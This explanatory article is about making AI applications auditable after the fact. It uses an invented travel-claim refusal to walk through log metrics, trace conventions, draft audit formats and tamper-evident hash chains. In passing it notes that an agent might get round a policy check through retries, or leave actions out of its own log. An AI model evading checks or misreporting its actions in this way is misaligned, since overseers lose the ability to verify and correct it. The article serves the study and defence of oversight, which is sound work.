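# Inspecting AI Decisions After the Fact: What Makes an AI System Auditable

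## What does it mean to inspect an AI application's decision after the fact?

Inspecting an AI application's decision after the fact means using stored evidence to reconstruct what the application did in one case, and judging that against a rule or an expectation. A customer's complaint, a lawsuit, a regulator's enquiry or a routine internal check may prompt the inspection. Organisations use automated systems to make decisions about credit, welfare, housing, jobs and immigration, and newer applications also send messages and change files. Someone who looks into such a decision weeks later depends on whatever the software and the people around it recorded at the time.

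An "AI decision" is usually the combined result of an AI model, some fixed rules, documents that the software looked up, and often a person who signs off, rather than a single act by a single machine.

### The model and the application around it

A *model* is a trained network that turns an input into an output, such as text or a score. The *application layer* is the software around the model. It consists of prompts (written instructions that accompany the input), retrieved documents, tools, rules, approval steps and the code that joins them. This layer performs actions the model cannot, such as opening a claim file or posting a letter.

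*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. It defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The EU's AI Act uses a similar distinction. The European Commission explains in its published answers about the law that a model is a component and becomes a system only when other parts, such as a user interface, are added.

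*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for developers and assessors, adds a layer in between, the "AI component", which is the model together with the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. If a scanner turns a doctor's letter into text and drops the word "no" from "no earlier episodes", the result will be wrong even if the model handles the text it receives correctly. The catalogue therefore covers assessment of the whole path from input to output in a given setting.

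Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between model and system is often ambiguous. Criminal liability can depend on where that boundary is drawn. In one case they describe, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the output. In 2023, the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but any personal data the model had already absorbed remained in it.

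### A refused travel claim

An invented case shows how the parts work together. A customer of a travel insurer claims 1,840 euros, and the file includes a doctor's letter. The insurer's AI assistant deals with the claim in eight steps:

1. The application fetches the claim file.
2. It fetches the insurance wording, the text that sets out what the insurance covers.
3. The model reads the doctor's letter and labels the illness pre-existing, meaning that the customer already had it before the cover began.
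4. A rule refuses claims for pre-existing illness unless a waiver exists, that is, an agreement to cover the illness anyway. The application finds no waiver.
5. Because the claim exceeds 1,500 euros, the application passes the case to a human handler.
6. The handler approves the refusal.
7. The model drafts a letter to the customer.
8. The application sends the letter.

The model contributed only at steps 3 and 7, and the decision was made before step 7, although the customer might well say that the AI refused the claim. The refusal required all of the label, the rule, the missing waiver and the handler's approval. With a waiver on file, the same label would not have triggered a refusal. If the claim had been for 1,400 euros, the threshold would not have sent it to a handler. If step 2 fetched an outdated wording, the refusal could be wrong even though the model read the letter correctly.

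In many applications, a programmer fixes the order of these steps in advance. In others, the model chooses what to do next by issuing *tool calls*, which are requests for the application to run a function, such as querying a database or sending an email. An application in which a model chooses a series of actions this way is an *agent*. Agents are harder to inspect because an inspector can't tell from the code alone which steps a given run took.

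Real insurers build similar systems. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, in which AI agents make recommendations and a claims professional always makes the payout decision. According to Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz*, one agent calculates the settlement from the claim details, policy terms, limits and deductibles, and another summarises all the agents' decisions and reasoning. The agents finish in under five minutes, and a person then reviews the summary and authorises payment. An inspector would want to know what else that person saw. If they saw only the summary, they checked the agents' account of the claim and perhaps not the claim itself. Allianz also announced in January 2026 that it was working with the AI company Anthropic to develop insurance systems that log every decision, its rationale and its data source.

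### Five questions for an inspector

Most of the evidence about a past decision is in a *log*, the stored record of a system's events, written as they happen. The linked log entries from one run of the application form a *trace*. Inspectors need different information from these records depending on the question they are trying to answer.

| Question | In the travel claim | Where an answer would come from |
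|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Which letter did the application fetch, what label came back, and what did the customer receive? | The log of the run |
| In what context? | Did the handler see the doctor's letter or only the label? Had an earlier attempt produced a different label? | The trace, including retries and approvals |
| Was it permitted? | Did a waiver exist? Did a claim of this size need a handler's approval? | The rules in force that day and the facts they applied to |
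| Who was responsible? | The handler, the team that wrote the rule, or the firm that supplied the model? | Records of approvals, authorship and contracts |
| Why did the model label the illness as it did? | What in the letter, or in the model's training, led to "pre-existing"? | Study of the model itself |

The first four questions follow *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The fifth question in that paper is whether the auditor can trust the evidence. Nian, Yuan and colleagues derive five conditions of auditability from their questions, and they say context is among the things existing tools neglect most. In their example, an office agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a modified version on the second attempt.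 Without that history, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got round the policy.

Some questions concern the application: what happened, in what context, whether the rules permitted it and who was responsible. An auditor can answer these from good records even if nobody understands the network's inner workings. The question about the label concerns the model, but even perfect knowledge of the model would not reveal whether the handler ever opened the doctor's letter. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, stress that problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purpose it serves, in mistaken assumptions about its use, or in the organisation around it.

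Explaining an AI application's decision is different from explaining its model's output. Suppose an insurer refused a claim because a rule excludes pre-existing illness, the model labeled the illness "pre-existing", and no waiver was found. We can explain the refusal this way without any research into neural networks. Explaining why the model chose that label is much harder.

The separation is not complete, though. Responsibility may depend on the reason for the label, since a misleading prompt points to the insurer and a weakness in training perhaps points to the supplier. The application's records can also narrow the search for that reason before anyone studies the model, for instance by showing that a word was dropped from the text before it reached the model.

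### From financial audit to reviewable decisions

Audits are much older than AI and most familiar from finance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation that typically checks compliance with standards set beforehand. Drawing on Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, the paper also describes an audit as an active process of making things auditable. The organisation and its auditors have to agree on what will count as acceptable evidence. The insurer therefore has to decide before the first claim arrives that it will keep the letter and the label.

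*Auditing* an AI application means reconstructing its behaviour from the evidence, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility. In the travel claim, an auditor would pull the trace, confirm which rule applied, look for the waiver and establish what the handler approved. *Auditability* means that a system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to do this. When auditing works, the result is *accountability*, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the refusal complied with the rules and who is responsible if it did not. Nian and colleagues, who separate the terms in this way, hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. A system can be auditable without being accountable, however, because an insurer may keep excellent records that nobody examines.

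These words entered European AI policy largely through the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list seven requirements, placing auditability under accountability and traceability under transparency. *Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was working at a given time. If the insurer has since replaced its model and rewritten its rule, traceability lets an auditor find the versions that handled this claim. The group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) uses the word slightly differently, to mean the ability to follow a piece of input data through every stage up to the decision, and EU law has its own wording.

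Cobbe and colleagues approach the subject through English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Courts reviewing these decisions generally ask whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right. The law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but a decision-maker must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and may take advice but not hand the decision over entirely. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can check an automated process in a similar way, by looking at what data went in, what came out and how people used it, mostly without an explanation of the model's workings.

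They call a process *reviewable* when the organisation keeps suitable records of commissioning, model building, decision-making and later investigation. They borrow this approach from public law but do not propose holding private firms to public-law standards. For the travel claim, it would extend the inspection well beyond the eight steps, to include who chose the 1,500-euro threshold and the tests the insurer ran on doctors' letters before launch. The rule against wholesale delegation also casts doubt on step 6, since a handler who approves every refusal within seconds may not be deciding anything.

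The records have to capture what actually happens, because daily practice drifts away from the manual. Cobbe and colleagues are equally firm that an organisation should not keep everything, since vast logs endanger privacy and can make the important entries hard to find. But an incomplete record can point to the wrong cause. If the insurer's log kept the label but not the scanned text, a scanner's mistake would look like the model's.

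They also follow Mark Bovens in treating accountability as a relationship in which an actor gives an account to a forum, which can question the actor and impose consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator, a professional body or the public, so the insurer may have to give several accounts of the same refusal. The customer probably wants to know which passage in the letter led to the refusal, while a regulator may care more about how the insurer treats such letters in general.

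### Explanation and interpretability

An *explanation* is an account, for a particular audience, of why one particular outcome occurred. The letter at step 7 might explain that the insurance does not cover illnesses that existed before the cover began, and that the doctor's letter describes such an illness. The handler would need a different explanation that includes the relevant passage and the result of the waiver check. *Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand how a model computes its output. In the travel claim, this means how well a researcher could follow the model's computation from the doctor's words to the label. An insurer can correctly explain the refusal as an application of its rule even if the model is largely uninterpretable.

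Official definitions of transparency, explainability and interpretability vary. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, links transparency to "what happened", explainability to "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability to "why" it did so and what the output means to the user. By these definitions, research into the network's internal mechanism belongs under explainability. The glossary of the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* treats interpretability as roughly the same as explainability, but then reserves explainability for what non-experts can understand. A supplier's promise of an "explainable" system therefore means little until the supplier says which question about a decision the system can answer.

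### Competing definitions of auditability

Auditability has the same problem. Most definitions treat it as a feature of the system. The expert group's glossary describes it as an AI system's ability to undergo assessment of its algorithms, data and design processes. Verma and colleagues also include the organisation's procedures, and point out that a system can be open to systematic evaluation even if it is not inherently transparent or explainable. In an older usage, Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019) treat auditability as a class of technologies that can increase trust, alongside those for fairness, explainability and safety, in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*.

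*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts that answer concrete audit questions. In this definition, an auditor is anyone with authority to examine the system for a specific purpose. The artefacts range from design documents to logs of the running system, and the system includes people and their unwritten knowledge.

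The questions that came up in two industrial projects were plain. One project dealt with software that extracts key information from environmental permits for a federal agency, and a typical question was whether a particular run had completed successfully. The other dealt with a health data platform. Its operators needed to know whether it had checked users' consent during data collection, and outside analysts asked which software libraries a given study had used.

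The choice of definition matters when someone cannot get access to the evidence. Suppose the supplier of the insurer's model keeps the full input and output of step 3 on its own servers and will not release them. Under Waltersdorfer and colleagues' definition, the application is not auditable for the customer's lawyer, who cannot get an answer, though it can be auditable for someone else. Somebody who looks only at the system might still call it auditable, because the evidence exists.

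The two approaches are more similar in practice than their wording suggests. Nian and colleagues require a system to expose its evidence as well as produce and preserve it, and their formal definition holds only relative to a stated set of policies. Under either approach, an insurer that wants an auditable application has to specify which questions it expects to answer. A log that proves the handler's approval may still contain nothing about the waiver, so nobody can tell from it whether the rule allowed the refusal.

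## What makes an AI system auditable, and what must it record?

The evidence that makes an AI system auditable has to support a finding that the auditor can defend. Nian and colleagues call that finding a *verdict* and write it as five items:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* is the context in which it took place, *ν* (nu) is the judgement that the action complied with a stated rule or violated it, *r* is the person or component responsible, and *σ* (sigma) is the protection of the evidence against later changes. In the travel claim, a complete verdict might be that the application refused 1,840 euros on its first attempt, after a handler's review; that the refusal complied with the insurer's rule on approvals; that the handler was responsible for approving it; and that digital signatures protect the log.

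Each item depends on a separate condition. The auditor must be able to recover the action, see the phases of the run around it, check the rule, trace responsibility and trust the evidence. Nian and colleagues argue that any one condition can fail while the others hold. For example, a log can contain every tool call but omit approvals, and a complete log may sit in a database that any administrator can edit. They derive the number five from the form of the verdict, but acknowledge that they have no formal proof the list is complete.

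### Scoring a log

Nian and colleagues treat a run as a sequence of steps, each with a type, an input, an output, a time and some context, such as whether anyone had approved it. A log entry keeps only some of these fields, so a log can be scored by comparing the fields it keeps with the steps that took place.

Suppose the insurer's log of the travel claim has entries for only six of the eight steps. It is missing step 2 (fetching the insurance wording) and step 6 (the handler's approval). All eight steps matter under the insurer's rules.

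| Measure | How to calculate it | Poor log |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Relevant steps with at least one field in the log ÷ all relevant steps | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 |
| Record fidelity | For each step in the log, needed fields that survive ÷ needed fields, then the average over those steps | 5.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.92 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases visible in the log ÷ phases that took place | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 |
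| Gap burden | Steps (or time) in the phases that the log misses | 1 step |
| Attribution completeness | Relevant steps with a full chain of responsibility ÷ all relevant steps | 5 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.63 |
| Structural policy decidability rate | Rules that the log can settle ÷ all rules | 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33 |

Record fidelity is the average share of needed fields that the log records, counting only the steps that appear in it. The needed fields are the smallest set that would let someone reconstruct what the step did to the outside world. Suppose step 3, the labelling of the illness, needs four fields: the text the model received, the instructions that came with it, the label it returned and the service that ran it. The poor log kept only the label and the service, so that step scores 0.5. If the other five entries are complete, the average is 5.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.92. A log can also have perfect coverage and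 a fidelity close to zero, for example if it notes "database query" every time without the query or its result.

A phase is an unbroken run of steps of the same kind. The travel claim has five: gathering documents (steps 1 and 2), assessing the claim (3 and 4), handing it over (5), approving the refusal (6) and informing the customer (7 and 8). The poor log has no entry for the approval. Gap burden measures how much is missing, because a log that shows 90% of phases could be missing one step or a thousand. However, the formulas do not specify how to divide a run into phases. If the insurer counted handover and approval as a single "human review" phase, the entry for step 5 would make that phase visible, and the same log would score 4 ÷ 4 with no gap.

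A chain of responsibility leads from whatever carried out the step back to whoever set it in motion. The poor log's entry for step 8 records the mail service but not the handler on whose authority the letter went out, so only five of the eight steps have a full chain. Chains get longer when agents delegate. In one of the paper's examples, agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The service returns sensitive data. If the log has only B's call, an auditor can identify B but not A, and cannot tell that the software selected the add-on during the run.

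Calculating these scores requires knowing what happened. An auditor with only the poor log can't tell whether the handler approved the refusal but the approval wasn't logged, or whether nobody approved it. Nian and colleagues leave this ambiguity as an open measurement problem and suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary. The insurer, however, can calculate the scores before launch by running test claims in which it knows every step.

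Under the paper's formal definition, a run is auditable if each score reaches a threshold that suits the deployment and the evidence is protected well enough against tampering. The paper gives no guidance on choosing the thresholds, and the averages can mislead. A log that lacked the handover and the drafting of the letter would also have a coverage rate of 0.75, but those two steps matter far less to an auditor than the approval. The decidability rate is more useful here because it depends on the rules the insurer has to follow.

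### Why a missing field can make a rule undecidable

Suppose the insurer has three rules:

- A handler must approve any refusal above 1,500 euros before the letter goes out.
- Every refusal must cite the insurance wording in force.
- Medical data may go only to approved services.

Nian and colleagues call such rules *structural policies*, meaning that a program can check them against recorded fields. The log may show that the application complied or that it violated the rule, or it may leave the rule undecidable, which they write as ⊥.

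To check the approval rule, an auditor needs the amount, the outcome, the time the letter went out, and the identity of the approver with the time of approval. The poor log has only the first three, so the auditor cannot determine whether the rule was followed. The log also shows that the application passed the case to a handler at step 5 and sent the letter at step 8, but this does not establish that someone approved the refusal in between. Inferring an approval would mean assuming that the software waited for one as it is supposed to, which is what the auditor is trying to check.

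The paper states this as a general proposition. Deciding a rule π requires a set of fields F. If some field in F is missing from the log entries for every step that could help decide π, including any approval steps, then π is undecidable from that log.

The proof takes three lines. Deciding the rule requires that the fields recovered from all those steps, pooled together, include everything in F. If a field in F is missing from every step, it is also missing from the pool, so the rule can't be decided. Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable".

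The poor log has no field for the approver, so it would be the same whether the handler approved the refusal of the travel claim or a fault let the letter go out without approval. Any method that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases, and would be wrong in one of them. Adding a million more entries of the same kind would not help, because they would lack the field too, so the omission affects every refusal the insurer makes.

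The proposition depends on choosing F carefully. For a claim of 1,400 euros, the approval rule is satisfied whether or not anyone approved the refusal, so the approver is not a needed field. If a rule requires both an approval and a written reason, a log that proves there was no written reason establishes a violation even if it doesn't record the approver. The proposition also holds in only one direction, because a log can contain every type of field and still leave the rule undecidable, for example when the name and time belong to the wrong step.

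The second rule fails for a similar reason. The entry for step 2, which would have shown which version of the wording the application fetched, is missing. If no other entry records the version and the customer's letter refers only to "your insurance terms", an auditor can look up the wording in force that day but has nothing to compare it with.

The third rule can be checked, because the surviving entries show which services received the doctor's letter and the insurer has a list of approved services. But the rule is a prohibition, so a breach could have occurred in a step missing from the log. We assume here that step 2 sends out only a product code and that the handler works on the insurer's own screens, so neither missing step could have sent medical data elsewhere. Without some such assurance, an auditor could say only that the recorded steps complied.

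One of the three rules is decidable, so the score is 0.33. If the log had also contained the version of the wording, the handler's identity and the time of approval, all three rules would have been decidable. The application has to record these fields at the time, because later analysis can't restore a field that left no trace. The insurer could still ask the handler what happened, but would have to rely on the handler's memory.

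Structural checks cannot verify some obligations. One example is a rule that handlers must give medical evidence proper consideration. Another, from the paper itself, is that an agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer. Nian and colleagues list such rules as an open problem.

### What to log

For each of its rules, an insurer can list the fields an auditor would need and make sure that some step records them. For an application like the travel assistant, this produces roughly the following list.

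| What to record | In the travel claim | A question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The doctor's letter as scanned, and the text that reached the model | Did the scanner or the model make the mistake? |
| Retrieved text | The insurance wording, with its version | Did the refusal rest on the wording in force? |
| Exact model version | The version that answered, as well as the name requested | Had the supplier changed the model? |
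| Prompt and settings | The labelling instructions and the settings that control randomness | Did the insurer's own instructions steer the label? |
| Tool arguments and results | The search for a waiver, and what came back | Did the application search under the right customer number? |
| Retries | An earlier labelling attempt | Did a first attempt produce a different label? |
| Blocked attempts | A letter that the application tried to send too early | Did a control stop it, and what did the application do next? |
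| Approvals | The handler's decision and the material on the screen | Did the handler see the doctor's letter? |
| Identities | The handler, the software components and the accounts they used | Who or what carried out each step? |
| Times | The start and end of each step | Did the approval come before the letter? |

The system needs to record results as carefully as arguments. If the search for a waiver failed because the database was down, the application might treat the failure as "no waiver" and refuse the claim. If the log contains only "no waiver", an auditor can't distinguish this failure from a successful search that found nothing.

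Several items on this long list contain medical or other personal data, so privacy law partly determines how much to keep. Deriving the list from rules at least limits it to fields that someone has a reason to consult.

### Traces and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Developers already collect much of this information in order to find slow or failing software. They usually store it as traces. A trace consists of *spans*, each of which represents one operation and has a name, a start time, an end time and a set of labelled fields. A span can contain other spans, so a trace of the travel claim might have this structure:

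- Handle travel claim
  - Fetch claim file
  - Fetch insurance wording
  - Label illness
    - Call model
  - Apply rule on pre-existing illness
    - Search for waiver
  - Review by handler
  - Draft letter
    - Call model
  - Send letter

The nesting shows that the application searched for a waiver as part of applying the rule, but not that it used the wording fetched earlier to draft the letter. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer those dependencies.

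Many monitoring tools use the formats of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI give fields common names so that different tools can read the same trace. For a call to a model, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the type of operation and the provider. They also call for the requested model, if available, and the seed (a number that makes a model's random choices more repeatable), if the request includes one. They recommend recording other settings and the model that actually answered, which has its own field because a request for "gpt-4" may reach a particular version such as "gpt-4-0613". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add operations for invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving documents, and fields for the agent's identity and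 version.

These conventions are unfinished. The project moved them into their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. On December 4 they still had the status "Development", which means field names can change, as Holloran (2026) warns developers in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*.

A bigger problem for auditors is that the defaults suit performance monitoring. Recording prompts, outputs and tool arguments is optional, and Holloran notes that it is off by default. There are sensible reasons for this. Prompts often contain personal data and can exceed the size limits of monitoring tools, and a monitoring supplier may have looser access controls than the company's own database. But if the insurer accepted the defaults, its trace of step 3 would contain the model's name, the duration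 and the amount of text, but not the doctor's letter or the label.

Many performance monitoring systems also save space by keeping only a sample of their traces, and OpenTelemetry specifies which fields should be available early so that the software can decide what to keep. An insurer can't predict which claims will lead to a complaint, so a sampled store may contain no record of one that does. The conventions also call for one span to cover a whole model call, including automatic retries. That span accurately measures how long the user waited, but an auditor would need a separate record of each attempt to see what went wrong in the earlier ones.

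The published conventions also have no named operation for a human approval or a policy check. The insurer can add its own fields for these, but other companies' tools may not recognize them.

Even standard fields take work to collect. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that developers have to find suitable places in each AI framework's code to record them, map the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. The project's members are testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

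### A draft format for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format designed for audits from the start. It is not a standard but an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual draft outside the organisation's publication streams. The revised version of August 19 expires in February 2027 unless it is replaced first, and under its own terms it should be cited only as "work in progress".

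The draft requires 12 fields in every record, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. The outcome can be a success, a failure, a timeout, "denied" (a check blocked the action) or "escalated" (the agent passed the matter to a person or to an agent with more authority). The draft therefore provides a standard way to record blocked attempts and handovers, which the OpenTelemetry conventions lack.

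One of the 12 fields shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif argues that a log written afterwards can describe what happened but can't prove that a check took place first. The draft therefore requires the application to record denied and escalated decisions before anything runs. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it requires one record of the authorisation and a second of the result for any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message. If the insurer followed this practice at step 8, an auditor could see whether the application had obtained permission before it sent the letter.

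The draft also addresses who should write the log. An agent that records its own actions could omit some, so in more demanding settings a separate component should keep the log, such as a gateway that all of the agent's requests pass through. The insurer probably runs both the agent and the gateway, and it has an interest in the outcome, so it could have a reason to alter the record even if, as Sharif holds, the gateway itself has none.

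The format has its own gaps. The model's identifier and the reference to the rule behind a decision are optional. So is the field for human intervention, the closest place to record the handler's approval. More importantly, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and instead stores a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a doctor's letter the insurer later produces is exactly the text the model received, but if the insurer has lost the letter, the hash reveals almost nothing about what it contained.

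Fingerprints work better when there are only a few possible texts. An auditor could calculate one for each version of the insurance wording and see which matches the log. But anyone who obtained the log could guess a short output such as "pre-existing" the same way, so a fingerprint doesn't always protect private information. An insurer that adopts the format would still need a second, more restricted store for the letters and outputs. The draft allows this and specifies that the record's identifier should link the two.

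Other proposals compete with this one. According to a separate IETF draft, existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated a task, what the user intended and how permissions changed. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), also a draft, sets out a format for records of agents' conversations. An insurer choosing a format today can't assume that any of them will last.

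### Changes between runs

A trace covers a single run, but a change made weeks earlier may have caused a bad decision. Suppose the trace shows that the model labelled the illness under version 14 of the insurer's instructions. An auditor would want to know who wrote version 14, how it differed from version 13, what tests it passed and who approved it. The trace doesn't include this information because none of these events happened while the system was processing the travel claim.

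Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a continuous record of such changes. It covers a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to operation and repair. Software adds an entry when, for example, a team retrains a model, installs a new version or changes a prompt. People add approvals, exemptions from normal controls, and formal statements about matters such as licensing, and each of these entries names the decision's owner and states its reason, scope and any conditions. For example, if an insurer approved new instructions only for claims under 5,000 euros, an auditor could use the record to check whether anyone had used them for a larger claim.

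The paper gives the example of an invented bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators want to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails. The paper proposes that all entries share identifiers for the model, the dataset and the installation, so investigators can filter them into a single timeline.

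Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that this is feasible. It records training runs automatically and lets managers enter approvals with a simple command. They have not tested whether auditors find the records useful, and suggest doing so in future work. They also say that a timeline does not establish causes. If complaints rose the week after the insurer introduced version 14, the record would give investigators reason to suspect the new instructions, but they would still have to find out whether those instructions changed any labels.

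This record can't replace the trace. Nian and colleagues object that its list of events focuses on the model's life cycle and leaves out what an agent does during a run, such as tool calls, retries and delegation. They regard the two approaches as complementary. For the travel claim, an auditor would need the trace to identify version 14 and the change record to find out where that version came from. The auditor can connect them only if both use the same version number, which is easy to overlook when different teams maintain them.

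### Evidence from a scan of agent code

It is hard to say how far real agents meet these conditions. Nian and colleagues used their own tool, Agent Audit, to scan the code of six open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings. Agent Audit classed 269 of them (44%) as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of the findings, an agent's tool accepted input from the model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

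The paper treats these results as indirect evidence about auditability. It argues that auditability requires security, because an agent with unchecked inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions, and one that doesn't verify other agents' identities can't support claims about who did what. Projects that neglect basic security probably also neglect the more demanding work of keeping audit records.

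That is plausible, but the scan does not measure it. A carefully secured agent might keep no log, and an insecure one might record every step, including the attack. The scan examined code, so it could not determine what fraction of a real run's steps would be logged or how many rules an auditor could decide. The paper calls the result a lower bound on the problem, but the 617 findings don't set a minimum or maximum for any of the paper's own scores.

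The raw number also needs caution because a count can shrink considerably after review. When the authors ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings and automatically classified 615 as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw is designed to trust its add-ons, so the same proportion may not apply to the six projects. The authors acknowledge that they relied on their own tools, examined only open-source software and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a single system.

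Their review of 11 earlier works is more relevant here. None of the works covers all five conditions, and apart from context, they most often neglect protection of the evidence. This is still a judgement about what researchers have specified in papers, and companies may keep better records internally. A direct test would be to give an agent a set of tasks, independently observe every step, and calculate how much of the run an auditor could recover from the log.

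### Does record fidelity replace interpretability?

Nian and colleagues consider interpretability, among other candidates, as a sixth condition for their framework, but reject it because they see it as "largely captured by Record Fidelity". If they are right, an organisation with good enough logs would have little need for research into how its models work.

Suppose the insurer in the travel claim repairs its log, so that the entry for step 3 contains the doctor's letter, the instructions, the settings, the exact model version and the label. Record fidelity for that step is now 1. A researcher has two theories about why the model produced that label. It may have responded to a sentence about treatment before the cover began, or it may have learned to associate that clinic's letterhead with long-term illness. The perfect record is consistent with both, so by the reasoning behind the paper's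 own proposition, the question is undecidable from the log.

The result follows from how the paper defines fidelity, which counts the fields needed to reconstruct a step's effect on the outside world. The paper explicitly excludes the model's internal states from what a log must cover, and interpretability can't be reduced to a measure that leaves out the model's computation. Adding the model's written reasoning to the log wouldn't solve this, because that text may not reflect what produced the label.

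The weaker claim, that rules like the insurer's three don't require interpretability, is more convincing than the claim that a good log provides it. None of the three rules requires an explanation of why the model produced its output, and the verdict has no item for one.

Other rules depend on the model's reasons. Suppose the insurer forbids the model to take a customer's nationality into account. A complete log is enough to establish compliance if it shows that the input contained neither the nationality nor any hint of it. But if the doctor's letter mentions the nationality, the log shows that the model had access to the information, not whether it affected the decision. To find out, someone would have to experiment on the model or study its internal workings, which would require the exact input and model version from the log.

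## How can an auditor tell whether the record was altered or cut short?

The insurer in the travel claim keeps the log of its own refusal, so its administrators control the main evidence if the customer sues. Having a supplier keep the log doesn't help if the dispute is about the supplier. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) makes this point about CloudTrail, Amazon's service for logging activity in its cloud. CloudTrail's protection against tampering depends on trusting Amazon, so it doesn't help someone in a dispute with Amazon.

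Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the IETF, that an agent that records its own actions can't by itself give outsiders *non-repudiation*, evidence that the responsible party can't later deny. Most techniques for protecting a log make it *tamper-evident*, so an auditor can detect later changes even if nobody could prevent them.

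### Hash chains

Sharif's draft uses a cryptographic hash function to compute the fingerprints it stores in place of raw data. SHA-256, a common choice for audit logs, turns text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a hash that looks unrelated, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

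Hashing each entry separately gives little protection, because someone who edits an entry can simply recalculate its hash. A *hash chain* includes the previous hash in each calculation:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here *e_i* is the entry at position *i*, *h_i* is its hash, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, which is "GENESIS" in the library that Ojewale and colleagues built. The software must also write entries in a fixed format, because an extra space would change the hash without changing the meaning.

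Suppose the doctor's letter in the travel claim included "no earlier episodes", and the model labelled the illness pre-existing anyway. After the customer complains, an employee deletes "no" from the text in entry 3 so that the label looks justified. An auditor then recalculates the hash chain. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Hash in the log | Hash the auditor calculates |
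|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch claim file | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Fetch insurance wording | b052 | b052 |
| 3. Label illness | 4fa9 | e813 |
| 4. Apply rule | 19d6 | 60bc |
| 5. Pass to handler | c3a7 | 2f4e |
| 6. Approve refusal | 8e20 | d195 |
| 7. Draft letter | 5b7f | 0ac8 |
| 8. Send letter | f264 | 973b |

The first mismatch is at entry 3. Entries 4 to 8 no longer match either, although nobody changed them, because each calculation starts from the previous hash. To hide the edit, the employee would have to replace six hashes, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain would then be consistent again, and only someone who had kept a copy of the old final hash, f264, could detect the edit.

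### Signatures, Merkle trees and checkpoints

A *digital signature* makes it harder to rebuild the chain. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives everyone a public key. Software uses the private key to calculate a signature for an entry, and anyone with the public key can check it. An employee who can edit the database but can't use the private key therefore can't sign the new hashes. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, have each organisation sign its log this way, and they note that the evidence holds only if nobody has stolen the key. The insurer can still rebuild the chain and sign the new hashes, because it holds its own private key.

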